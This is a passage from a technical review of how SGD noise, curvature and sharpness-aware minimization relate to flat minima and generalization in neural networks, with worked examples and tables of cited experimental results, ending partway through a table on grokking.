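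Real SGD noise follows the curvature, which changes the argument. If $C$ equals the Hessian, then $\sigma^2=h$ and the variance of the weight becomes $\eta/(2B)$ in every valley, so wide valleys no longer hold a wider cloud of weights. The average excess loss is then

$$\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

as Jastrzębski and colleagues derive. At a given loss, stronger noise means a lower trace.

The preference for flat valleys now comes from differences in temperature. A valley of curvature $h$ has temperature $T = \eta h/(2B)$, and the time needed to cross a barrier of height $\Delta L$ grows roughly as $e^{\Delta L/T}$. With a step size of 0.01, batches of ten and a barrier of 0.01, this exponential is about 7 at a curvature of 10 and about 500 million at a curvature of 1. The bias against sharp valleys can be much stronger than with uniform noise, but it no longer matches the number of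 bits. Huang and Deng point out that with such noise, the weights need not settle into any distribution of the form $e^{-L/T}$. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, likewise found in simulations that Jastrzębski's relationships may hold only in the special case they were derived for, and that the Hessian and the gradient covariance matter separately.

Training also stops long before any equilibrium. The odds for two valleys assume that the weights have crossed between them many times, which Jastrzębski and colleagues say takes exponentially long. Hoffer and colleagues measured the weights' distance from their starting point and found that it grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a run ten times as long adds only a fixed distance.

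Finally, the analogy treats training as continuous motion, although the steps are finite. The exact variance becomes infinite at the stability threshold, $h=2/\eta$, but the approximation $v\approx T/h$ stays finite at any positive curvature. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) includes corrections for finite steps. It also gives a one-weight example in which gradient descent, with a large step size and no batch noise, leaves a sharp local minimum and reaches a wider, deeper one.

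### How noise makes sharp minima unstable

SGD can leave a minimum even when the gradient noise there is zero. Suppose a network has one weight and two training examples, both with zero loss at $w=0$. The first has curvature 0 and the second has curvature 300, so the average is 150. With a step size of 0.01, full-batch gradient descent is stable for curvature below 200, and here it halves the weight's distance from the minimum at every step. If SGD uses one example per batch, the first example leaves $w$ unchanged and the second multiplies it by $1-0.01\times300=-2$. The distance doubles every time SGD draws the second example, so the weight moves away from the minimum unless it starts exactly there.

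With many weights, the noise in all directions adds up. Let $L$ be the loss at a point near a minimum with zero loss, and suppose that the noise variance along a direction of curvature $h_i$ is $2h_iL/B$, as in the regression example. On average, the noise in one step then contributes

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i h_i\,\frac{2h_iL}{B}=\frac{\eta^2\sum_ih_i^2}{B}\,L$$

to the loss after that step. If the factor in front of $L$ is above 1, the average loss grows exponentially. A stable minimum must therefore satisfy

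$$\sqrt{\sum_ih_i^2}\le\frac{\sqrt B}{\eta}$$

The left side is the *Frobenius norm* of the Hessian. In *The alignment property of SGD noise*, Wu, Wang and Su (2022) prove a bound of this kind, replacing the exact proportionality with an alignment factor $\mu$ that measures how closely the noise follows the curvature. The right side becomes $\sqrt{B/\mu}\,/\eta$. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights fits all the examples exactly, that the network is nearly linear in its weights near that setting, and that $\mu$ doesn't fall toward zero. The bound limits which minima SGD can stay at but doesn't explain how SGD reaches them.

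Unlike the full-batch threshold, this bound limits the curvature of many directions jointly. With a step size of 0.01 and batches of 50, the Frobenius norm can be at most 707 if $\mu=1$. For a single direction, the full-batch threshold of 200 is stricter. But if 4,400 directions are equally curved, the bound limits each to a curvature of 10.7. Describing each direction then takes 2.1 fewer bits than at a curvature of 200. For all 4,400, that is about 9,300 fewer bits.

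Trained networks benefit less from the bound because their curvatures are very unequal. One eigenvalue of 100 contributes as much to the sum of squares as 10,000 eigenvalues of 1. A few steep directions can therefore account for most of the sum the bound allows, and the bound then has little effect on the many shallow directions that contribute most of the description length. Wu, Wang and Su leave open whether the Frobenius norm is related to generalization.

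### The edge of stochastic stability

With small batches, the top eigenvalue of the full Hessian levels off below the full-batch threshold of $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that *Batch Sharpness* settles at $2/\eta$ instead. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. The top eigenvalue is generally smaller than Batch Sharpness, so it stays below the threshold.

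The full Hessian is a poor guide to stability in the example with curvatures 0 and 300. Its curvature is the average, 150, which looks stable, but each step uses either 0 or 300. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that the loss in minibatch training can keep oscillating for reasons unrelated to instability, so oscillation doesn't prove that a run has reached the edge.

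Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain how far below the threshold the top eigenvalue settles. They add noise to Damian and colleagues' equation for the swing $x$ along the most curved direction, where $y$ is again the top eigenvalue minus $2/\eta$:

$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t-\eta\zeta_t$$

The random term $\zeta_t$ is the gradient noise along that direction, with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The equation for $y$ stays the same, so the top eigenvalue still stops drifting when the average of $x^2$ is $2\alpha/\beta$, where the upward push from descent ($\alpha$) balances the downward push from the swings ($\beta$). But the noise now feeds the swings at every step. To keep them from growing beyond this size, the factor $1+\eta y$ must be slightly below 1, which makes $y$ negative. Balancing the two effects gives

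$$\text{top eigenvalue}\approx\frac2\eta-\frac{\eta\beta\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}$$

With the earlier values of $\eta=0.01$, $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=200{,}000$, a noise variance of 0.1 lowers the top eigenvalue from 200 to 195. Halving the batch size doubles the variance to 0.2, which lowers the top eigenvalue to 190.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01. In a fully connected network, the top eigenvalue settled at 208 with the full batch, 207 with batches of 1,000 and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it fell from 202 to 131. The gap should be inversely proportional to the batch size, but in the fully connected network it shrank somewhat faster, as the batch size to the power −1.27. They mainly tested how the gap changes with batch size, because its predicted absolute size depends heavily on how one measures $\alpha$. The theory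 also assumes one unstable direction, moderate noise, and constant $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The effect on description length is small. Going from 208 to 191 saves 0.06 bits for that direction, and going from 202 to 131 saves 0.3 bits.

### Noise in the labels

If a network fits every example exactly, minibatch noise disappears and ordinary SGD stops. It keeps moving if someone adds a fresh random error to the correct output each time the network sees it. In the two-weight network with output $w_1w_2$ and correct output 1, let $r$ be the difference between the output and the noisy label. One step of gradient descent then changes the imbalance between the weights by exactly

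$$w_1^2-w_2^2\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta^2r^2)\,(w_1^2-w_2^2)$$

Every step with a nonzero error makes the weights more equal. Suppose the label is randomly 0.5 or 1.5, the step size is 0.01 and the weights start at $(3,0.33)$. After about 27,000 steps, the difference between the squared weights has halved, the weights are near $(2.16,0.46)$ and the trace has fallen from 9.1 to 4.9. Eventually the weights approach $(1,1)$, where the trace has its lowest value, 2. The drift is slow because its speed depends on the square of the step size. Damian, Ma and Lee proved in 2021 that SGD with label noise prefers flat minima in a more general setting.

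The drift in the previous example only rescales the network, but drift can also change the function the network computes. A model with output $u^2x_1+v^2x_2$, trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 1, has zero loss whenever $u^2+2v^2=1$. The trace of the Hessian there is $4+8v^2$. Label noise drives $v$ toward zero, so the model stops using its second input. This solution is flatter and takes fewer bits to describe, since a weight of zero can be left out. Whether it predicts better depends on whether the second input affects the correct output.

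Label noise doesn't always lower the trace. Huang and Deng's observation that uneven label noise can reverse the bias already holds in a network with one hidden unit and two outputs. Let the input be 1, the incoming weight $w$, the outgoing weights $a$ and $b$, and the correct outputs 1 and 3. At zero loss, the trace of the Hessian of half the summed squared errors is

$$2w^2+a^2+b^2=2w^2+\frac{10}{w^2}$$

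The trace is lowest at $w\approx1.5$, where it equals 8.9. With equally noisy labels, SGD drifts to that point. If only the first label is noisy, the drift depends only on the first output's curvature, $w^2+a^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$. In that case, a network that starts at the flattest point moves away from it, and its trace rises from 8.9 to 12. Label noise is therefore not guaranteed to favor the flattest solution in real data, where some kinds of examples have more label errors than others.

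### Matching SGD without noise

If noise were necessary for good generalization, full-batch training could not match SGD however well one tuned it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.7% |
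| Full batch, otherwise the same recipe | 300 | 75.4% |
| Full batch, longer training with a new step size schedule | 3,000 | 87.4% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.9% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.7% |

Gradient clipping shortens any step whose gradient is too large, which reduces the loss spikes of full-batch training. All these runs still altered the images at random, so Geiping and colleagues removed that source of randomness too by making ten fixed altered copies of each image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.1 percent accuracy, and SGD reached 95.2 percent.

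Adding noise without small batches did not have the same effect. Adding random errors to the full gradient in the original 300-step run lowered accuracy from 75.4 to 61.4 percent, while multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.3 percent. In another run, SGD went through the same batches in the same order on every pass and still reached 95.3 percent. Neither result fits the idea that uniform random perturbation finds the good minima.

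The penalty in the last row, however, puts back part of what the noise does. It comes from earlier analyses, according to which SGD with finite steps behaves on average as if it were minimizing

$$L+\frac\eta4\times\text{average of }\|g_B\|^2$$

where $g_B$ is the gradient on one batch. For random batches, the average of $\|g_B\|^2$ is the squared length of the full gradient plus $\mathrm{Tr}(C)/B$, the total variance of SGD noise. The penalty therefore steers training away from places where SGD would be noisy. If the noise follows the curvature as in the regression example, $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ is $2L$ times the trace of the Hessian, so at a given loss the penalty favors a lower trace.

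Geiping and colleagues thus show that training does not need randomness, though it may still need the bias that SGD noise introduces. That bias accounts for a small part of the difference in their experiment. Of the 20.3 percentage points between SGD and the first full-batch run, longer training and clipping recovered 18.4, and the penalty in the last row added 1.8. Smith, Elsen and De tuned the usual settings without adding such a penalty, which may explain why they still found an advantage for smaller batches.

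In plots of the loss along a random direction, the penalized network looked about as flat as the SGD network, and the first full-batch network looked much sharper. The curvature along a random direction is on average the trace divided by the number of weights, so these plots are a rough check of the trace. They cannot show whether the penalized network takes as few bits to describe as the SGD network, because the number of bits depends on how the curvature is spread over the directions.

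## Whether flatter networks generalize better

Geiping and colleagues matched SGD's accuracy without its noise, but they measured flatness only roughly and did not vary it independently of other factors. Some researchers have compared flatness with test error across hundreds or thousands of networks, while others have trained networks to be flat.

Their results bear on three claims: that flatter networks tend to have lower test error, that training for flatness lowers test error, and that flatness is the reason. Each can hold without the next. Suppose a larger step size lowers both curvature and test error, but through separate mechanisms. Flatter networks would then have lower test error, but lowering the curvature in some other way would not reduce the error. Similarly, a method for finding flat minima could lower test error for a reason unrelated to flatness.

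### Ranking thousands of image classifiers

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested how well 40 measures ranked networks by the gap between test and training error. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three possible values each, and aimed to stop each network at the same training loss. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained over 10,000 networks.

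Their score is a rank correlation, the share of pairs a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Measures of sharpness did best overall. The highest score in their main comparison was 0.48, for a worst-case measure of how far the weights can move, in proportion to their size, before the training error passes 10 percent. This measure ordered 74 percent of pairs correctly. The number of weights scored −0.18, so larger networks tended to have smaller gaps.

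Jiang and colleagues also compared networks that differ in only one setting. The table compares the score of the same sharpness measure with that of a simple guess based on the setting itself, such as that a larger step size is better.

| Setting that varies | Sharpness | Guess from the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Step size | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
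| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |

For batch size, step size and weight decay, sharpness ranks the networks about as well as the setting does. One would expect this whether these settings work through flatness or only produce it as a by-product. For dropout, which switches off random units during training, sharpness is nearly useless, and a version of the measure that does not scale the shifts to the weights scored −0.36.

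To separate the two explanations, Jiang and colleagues tested how much information a measure adds when some of the settings are already known. With up to two settings known, the best sharpness measure removed at least 5.4 percent of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks has the smaller gap. For comparison, ranking networks by the true gap with random errors of about two percentage points removed 16.4 percent. So sharpness provides some information beyond the known settings, but the test cannot hold all seven settings fixed, because then nothing would vary.

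Averages over many comparisons also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 generalization measures under many controlled changes of the training setup. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization for at least one of these changes. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalization measures are fragile, and its tests include flatness measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds.

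### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Jiang tested small convolutional networks, and not all of the sharpness measures corrected for rescaling. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more varied models. For the ImageNet models, the main version of the measure allows each weight to change by up to 0.2 percent, finds the largest rise in training loss this can cause on each batch of 256 examples, and averages the results across batches.

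They also computed the measure after standardizing each network's outputs. If a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs can lower both its loss and its sharpness. Standardizing removes this effect. In the table, a positive correlation means flatter networks had lower test error.

| Networks | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and others | Near zero or negative |
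| 72 versions of CLIP, a model of images and text, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Step size, training length and others | No useful ranking on ImageNet, negative on unusual images |
| 50 versions of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to compare sentences | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| 200 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Step size, augmentation, SAM and others | Strong among networks with the same augmentation, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
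| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | No strong positive correlation, and −0.68 without standardized outputs |

The BERT models are a particularly clean comparison because they differed only in random seed. On one set of sentence pairs unlike the training data, their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 percent, and sharpness did not predict which models would fail. The flattest networks in each group did not reliably do well either, so the results do not support even the weaker claim that flatness is sufficient for good generalization.

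Andriushchenko and colleagues think sharpness mostly reflects the step size. Larger steps gave flatter networks in their CIFAR-10 and CLIP experiments. Larger steps often help when a network trains from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can destroy useful features that the original model learned from a much larger dataset. This would explain why the flatter CLIP models did worse on unusual images.

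Some of these results are weaker evidence against the coding argument than they seem. The description-length bounds apply only to new data from the same source as the training data, so failures on unusual images do not contradict them. Worst-case measures of flatness are also a poor guide to description length. But the ImageNet transformers showed no positive correlation between flatness and generalization on ordinary test images either, and average-case measures did not predict generalization consistently.

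A small model shows why no single sharpness measure can work everywhere. Let a linear predictor have coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are weights. With a suitable scaling of the shifts, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and worst-case sharpness to the largest $|\beta_i|$. A solution with coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$ has a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ has a sum of 2 and a maximum of 0.5. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. If only a few inputs affect the true output, the average-case measure is the better guide. In 200 such models trained on a problem like this, it had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss.

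The evidence on the Hessian's top eigenvalue is also mixed. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017), larger batches raised it, but regularized networks generalized better even though their top eigenvalues tended to be higher. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) used the top eigenvalue to choose among snapshots of a network during training. The snapshot with the lowest top eigenvalue was 55.4 percent accurate, while one chosen by another Hessian-based criterion was 56.9 percent accurate.

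*Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) provides more favorable evidence from about 350 solutions of small networks. An upper bound on the top eigenvalue was associated with their test scores, and the solutions with extreme values had badly distorted boundaries between the classes. An extreme top eigenvalue may be a warning sign of poor generalization, even if moderate differences mean little.

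### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that lowers the worst loss within a small radius $\rho$ of the current weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, derived it from a PAC-Bayes bound. Apart from weight decay, the objective is

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

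Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one step uphill:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon)$$

Take the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ at the point $(2,0.6)$, with $\rho=0.1$ and a step size of 0.1:

1. The gradient is $(0.12,0.40)$, which has a length of 0.42.
2. Moving a distance of 0.1 in this direction leads to $(2.029,0.696)$, where the loss is higher.
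3. The gradient there is $(0.286,0.835)$.
4. SAM returns to $(2,0.6)$ and takes a downhill step with this second gradient, which leads to $(1.971,0.517)$.

Ordinary gradient descent would move the weights to $(1.988,0.560)$. The difference between the squared weights, $w_1^2-w_2^2$, falls from 3.640 to 3.619 with SAM but only to 3.639 with gradient descent, so SAM drifts faster toward the flattest solution at $(1,1)$. As with label noise, the drift in this network only rescales the weights.

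Each SAM step needs two gradients instead of one, so in the CIFAR experiments Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data. The table gives some of their test error rates in percent.

| | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-100, heavily regularized network | 10.6 | 10.3 |
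| ImageNet, 50 layers, 100 passes | 22.9 | 22.5 |
| ImageNet, 152 layers, 400 passes | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| CIFAR-10 with 40% of training labels corrupted | 31.2 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with 80% of training labels corrupted | 73.8 | 22.1 |

SAM's gain was small where the network already had strong regularization. It was largest with corrupted labels, as expected from the coding argument, since a network can only store random labels one by one. But mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, achieved much of this gain without SAM. It reduced the error to 10.0 percent with 40 percent of the labels corrupted, and to 29.8 percent with 80 percent corrupted.

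SAM found flatter minima than SGD. In a network without batch normalization, the top Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM, and the eigenvalues were also lower overall. The drop in the top eigenvalue alone shortens the description length by 2.3 bits.

SAM remains the standard method of this kind. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for a new curvature penalty, which reaches similar flatness but works only for networks with one hidden layer. Researchers are still revising SAM's one-step approximation, as in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026).

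### Why SAM helps

SAM's success does not establish that flatness improves generalization. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) found in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that lowering the largest Hessian eigenvalue does not always improve generalization, and they question whether this eigenvalue measures generalization at all.

In practice, SAM also departs from its derivation. The bound concerns the worst shift of the weights for the whole training set, but SAM finds a separate worst shift for each batch, or for each part of a batch when several processors share the work. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups of examples gave better test accuracy, even though they take SAM further from the quantity in the bound. They also found that sharpness measured on smaller groups predicted the generalization gap better.

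SAM is simpler to interpret when each group contains one example. If a network with one output fits an example exactly, the squared error on that example curves in only one direction, so the top eigenvalue of its Hessian equals the trace. Averaging these traces over the examples gives the trace of the full Hessian. Earlier theory shows that SAM with batches of one, a small radius and a small step size tends toward solutions with a low trace.

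*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) uses this version to test whether the flattest solutions generalize. In the task, an input consists of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and train on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs.

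If the hidden units have biases, one can build a pure lookup solution. Each unit responds to a single training input because its bias sets a threshold that no other input reaches. The network gets every training example right and outputs zero for every other input. A reusable algorithm needs only four units, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers.

Both networks have the lowest possible trace. When a network fits every example exactly, the trace of the Hessian of the squared error is

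$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_w f_w(x_i)\|^2$$

Wen and colleagues prove that each squared length in this sum is at least $2\sqrt{31}$ here, so the trace is at least $4\sqrt{31}\approx22.3$. A network reaches this minimum if each training input activates just one unit and the weights into and out of that unit are balanced. The lookup solution and the four-unit rule both meet these conditions. The trace measures only how the outputs on training inputs respond to the weights, so it is unaffected by the lookup units' failure to respond to any other input.

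The number of bits does distinguish the two networks. In the lookup solution, each of 100 directions has a curvature of 0.22. In the four-unit rule, with 25 training inputs per unit, four directions have a curvature of about 3 and the other 96 share the rest, mostly at much lower values. By the formula $\sum_i\tfrac12\log_2(nh_i)$, restricted to directions with some curvature, the rule takes roughly 100 fewer bits. So the example refutes the claim that a low trace guarantees generalization, but not the claim about short descriptions.

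Small changes to the architecture altered both the theory and the outcome of training:

| Hidden layer | Do all of the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified batch normalization | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A unit without a bias responds to every input on one side of a plane through the origin, so with enough training examples it cannot respond to only one of them. Wen and colleagues prove that a low trace then limits the size of the weights and the test error. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the input dimension.

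In networks with biases, pushing for flatness with SAM did harm. SAM reached a much lower trace than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test accuracy was much worse and began to fall further after 4,000 passes through the data.

The result for layer normalization, which rescales the hidden activity for each input, is the most puzzling. A lookup solution is again among the flattest, yet training with SAM produced a network that generalizes almost perfectly. Something other than the final trace must have led training to that network, and Wen and colleagues do not identify it.

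SAM with batch normalization also led to an interpretable solution. The four largest hidden units responded almost entirely to the first two inputs, in the four combinations of signs that the rule requires. Training for flatness can therefore produce a reusable algorithm, at least on this task. But these are tiny networks trained on artificial data, and the table shows that the results depend heavily on details.

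### Where a theorem links flatness to the true function

Theorems connect the flattest solution to the correct one for some restricted problems. *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) studies the task of reconstructing a table of numbers from partial information. The true table has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows.

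Suppose, for example, that three entries of a two-by-two table are known to be 1 and the fourth, $x$, is missing. A model represents the table as a product of two matrices, with enough weights to fit the known entries whatever $x$ is. The loss is half the summed squared error on the known entries, and the lowest possible trace of its Hessian is 6.9 if $x=0$, 6 if $x=1$ and 8 if $x=2$. The overall minimum is at $x=1$, which makes the two rows equal. The flattest solution therefore fills in the simplest pattern, and it predicts the missing entry correctly only if the true table follows that pattern.

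Ding and colleagues prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, the solutions with the lowest trace recover the truth exactly in several problems of this type, including networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. For tables with missing entries, as in the example, they prove a weaker form of recovery, though their experiments suggest that recovery is exact there too.

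Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, extend this to ReLU networks and some related types. Their data follow a *multi-index model*, in which the correct output depends on only a few directions in the input space. The main result needs several assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and there are as many training examples as input dimensions.
- The network has one hidden layer without biases and at least twice as many hidden units as examples, and the units do not respond too similarly.
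- The true function is a sum of functions of one direction each, and a network of the same type can reproduce it almost exactly.
- The labels contain almost no noise. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, the noise can be at most about 0.00007 times a constant.

Under these assumptions, any network that fits the data and has a trace within a constant factor of the lowest possible one also has a low test loss, which falls as the number of examples grows. Vardhan and colleagues also show that if a ReLU network fits $n$ examples with hidden units that point away from the relevant directions, its trace is about $\sqrt n$ times the minimum, even after the most favorable rescaling. With 10,000 examples, its trace is about 100 times the minimum. In their experiments, the flattest solution generalized for most of the functions covered by the theory, but not when the function was one ReLU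 of one direction.

They argue that Wen's counterexample does not apply to their setting. It requires every training input to be a corner of the smallest convex shape containing them all, so that one unit can cut it off from the rest, and they consider this unlikely for Gaussian inputs. But when there are no more examples than dimensions, every input is practically certain to be a corner. For example, three random points in three-dimensional space are the corners of a triangle. So if the network has biases, a lookup solution with the lowest possible trace also exists for their data. This makes their claim that the result extends to networks with biases doubtful, unless the other assumptions exclude such solutions.

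## Lookup tables and general rules in small networks

Wen and colleagues' lookup network and four-unit rule had the same trace, although the lookup network only stores its training examples and the rule computes the right answer for every input. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a similar pair of networks to explain grokking. Each input is again a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of the first two numbers. Both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units with biases.

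### One unit per example or one per pattern

Suppose each input has ten numbers, so that there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the training set contains 200 of them.

The lookup network has one hidden unit for each training example. The unit's incoming weights are the example's numbers times 2, and its bias is −18. The example gives the unit a total input of 20 − 18 = 2, which an outgoing weight of 0.5 or −0.5 turns into the correct output. Any other input differs in at least one number, so the total is 16 − 18 = −2 or lower and the unit stays off. The network therefore outputs zero for all 824 inputs outside the training set.

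The rule network has one hidden unit for each of the four sign patterns of the first two numbers. Each unit's incoming weights are 2 or −2 for these two numbers and zero for the rest, and its bias is −2. If both signs match the unit's pattern, its total input is 4 − 2 = 2. Otherwise the total is −2 or lower. Exactly one unit responds to each input, and the network gives the correct output for all 1,024 inputs.

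The factor of 2 is a scale $r$ that can take any positive value. With $d$ numbers per input and half the mean squared error as the loss, Harwani proves that both networks have the trace

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=r^2+\frac{d+1}{r^2}$$

which is 6.75 here. Only one unit responds to each training example. The output changes at a rate of 2 with that unit's outgoing weight, and at a rate of 0.5 with its bias and each of its ten incoming weights. The squares of these twelve rates add up to 6.75.

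Other measures depend on whether examples share a unit. In the lookup network they never do, so each example contributes its own direction, with a curvature of 6.75/200 = 0.034. For the rule network, the calculation assumes that each unit handles 50 examples and that the eight irrelevant numbers are balanced and uncorrelated within each group. Groups of 50 can only come close to this, so the rule network's eigenvalues are approximate. The output responds to the outgoing weight, the bias and the two relevant weights in the same way for all 50 examples, so these responses add up in a single direction with curvature 4.75 × 50/200 = 1.19. Each of the eight irrelevant weights adds a direction with curvature 0.0625, giving nine curved directions per unit and 36 in all.

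| | Lookup network | Rule network |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.034 | 1.19 |
| Frobenius norm of the Hessian | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| Curved directions | 200 | 36 |
| Bits, by $\sum_i\tfrac12\log_2(nh_i)$ over curved directions | 275 | 74 |
| Sum of squared weights | 72,850 | 49 |

Only the equal traces come from Harwani's paper. The other figures are calculations for this one example. Which network counts as flatter or simpler depends on the measure. The lookup network is 35 times flatter by top eigenvalue, but the two are equally flat by trace. The rule network is simpler by both number of bits and size of weights.

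The pressures that training puts on curvature would favor the lookup network. Full-batch gradient descent could stay at the lookup network with any step size below 59, but at the rule network only with a step size below 1.7. The stability bound for small batches, which limits the Frobenius norm, is also five times easier for the lookup network to meet.

The bit counts assume weights between −1 and 1. If the range runs from −18 to 18, as the lookup network's biases require, the lookup network takes about 1,109 bits and the rule network about 224. Both exceed the 200 bits needed to list the answers. But doubling the training set would double the bits for the list and the lookup network, while adding only 18 bits to the rule network.

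Harwani also considers rule networks whose units check more than the first two numbers. All of them compute the rule correctly and have the same trace. In the extreme case, units check all ten numbers, and the network is a complete table with one unit for each of the 1,024 inputs. On the 200 training examples, it uses the same units as the lookup network, so its training loss has the same nonzero curvatures. No measure based on those curvatures can distinguish a table that is correct on every input from one that is correct on only a fifth of them. The complete table has a larger sum of squared weights (373,000), so choosing the network with the smaller sum would select the incomplete table.

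### Flatness at the onset of generalization

The measurements that first suggested a role for flatness in grokking used relative flatness, which combines curvature with the size of the weights. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on half of a modular arithmetic table for a million steps. They tracked the upper bound on relative flatness that Opazo later criticized, measured at the last layer. This bound, where a lower value means a flatter solution, stayed high while the network only memorized and dropped sharply around the time test accuracy began to rise. Neural collapse, in which the last layer's inputs form tight clusters by class, had already begun during memorization. In an image classifier, Han and colleagues could suppress this clustering without losing accuracy.

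Since timing alone does not establish a cause, they also pushed networks away from flat solutions by subtracting a multiple of the measure from the training loss. This lowered accuracy on held-out images from about 78 to 60 percent on CIFAR-10 and from about 43 to 38 percent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When they removed this term partway through training, accuracy rose sharply to its usual level. Over the rest of the CIFAR-10 run, the measure fell from 2,210 to 1.9. Two small language models behaved similarly when fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of sentences.

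Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalization, though elsewhere they call it "potentially necessary". The weaker wording fits better. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10 percent accuracy, so a network with 60 percent accuracy has generalized a good deal, even though its relative flatness measure is a thousand times higher than at the end of training.

The penalty may also have harmed accuracy because it encourages uncertain predictions. One factor in the measure is largest when the network is undecided between classes, so increasing the measure conflicts with fitting the labels. Han and colleagues describe this conflict. They had to fix the length of the last layer's inputs and cap its weights to keep training stable. When they removed the penalty, they also let the length of those inputs vary again, so more than flatness changed.

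Harwani objects that the measure can change a lot when only the network's confidence or scale changes. For example, the measure is 0.42 for a classifier with one feature of size 1 and two classes, whose last-layer weights are 1 and −1. Multiplying both weights by 5 reduces the measure to 0.0045 and makes the network more confident, but doesn't change which class it picks for any input. Confidence and weight size can both change during grokking while the network learns to generalize, so a drop in the measure does not show that flatness caused the improvement. Opazo's experiment supports this doubt, since networks grokked on schedule with the bound held about 100 times too high.

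Han and colleagues also acknowledge that encouraging flatness does not improve generalization nearly as much as discouraging flatness harms it. If memorizing networks generalized poorly because they lacked flatness, encouraging it should help.

### Flat networks that did not grok

Harwani tested this with SAM by training one-layer and two-layer transformers on 30 percent of the sums modulo 97 or 113. The networks trained with or without weight decay and with or without SAM, using nine SAM radii and five random seeds per setting. The table gives average results for addition modulo 97, with a radius of 0.5 where SAM was on. Each cell lists the one-layer result first and the two-layer result second.

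| | Runs that generalized | Top eigenvalue | Relative-flatness bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 | 0.0017 / 4.1 | 27 / 1,669 |
| SAM | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 | 0.0003 / 0.001 | 2.3 / 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 / 4 of 5 | 0.16 / 23,300 | 15 / 3.8 million |
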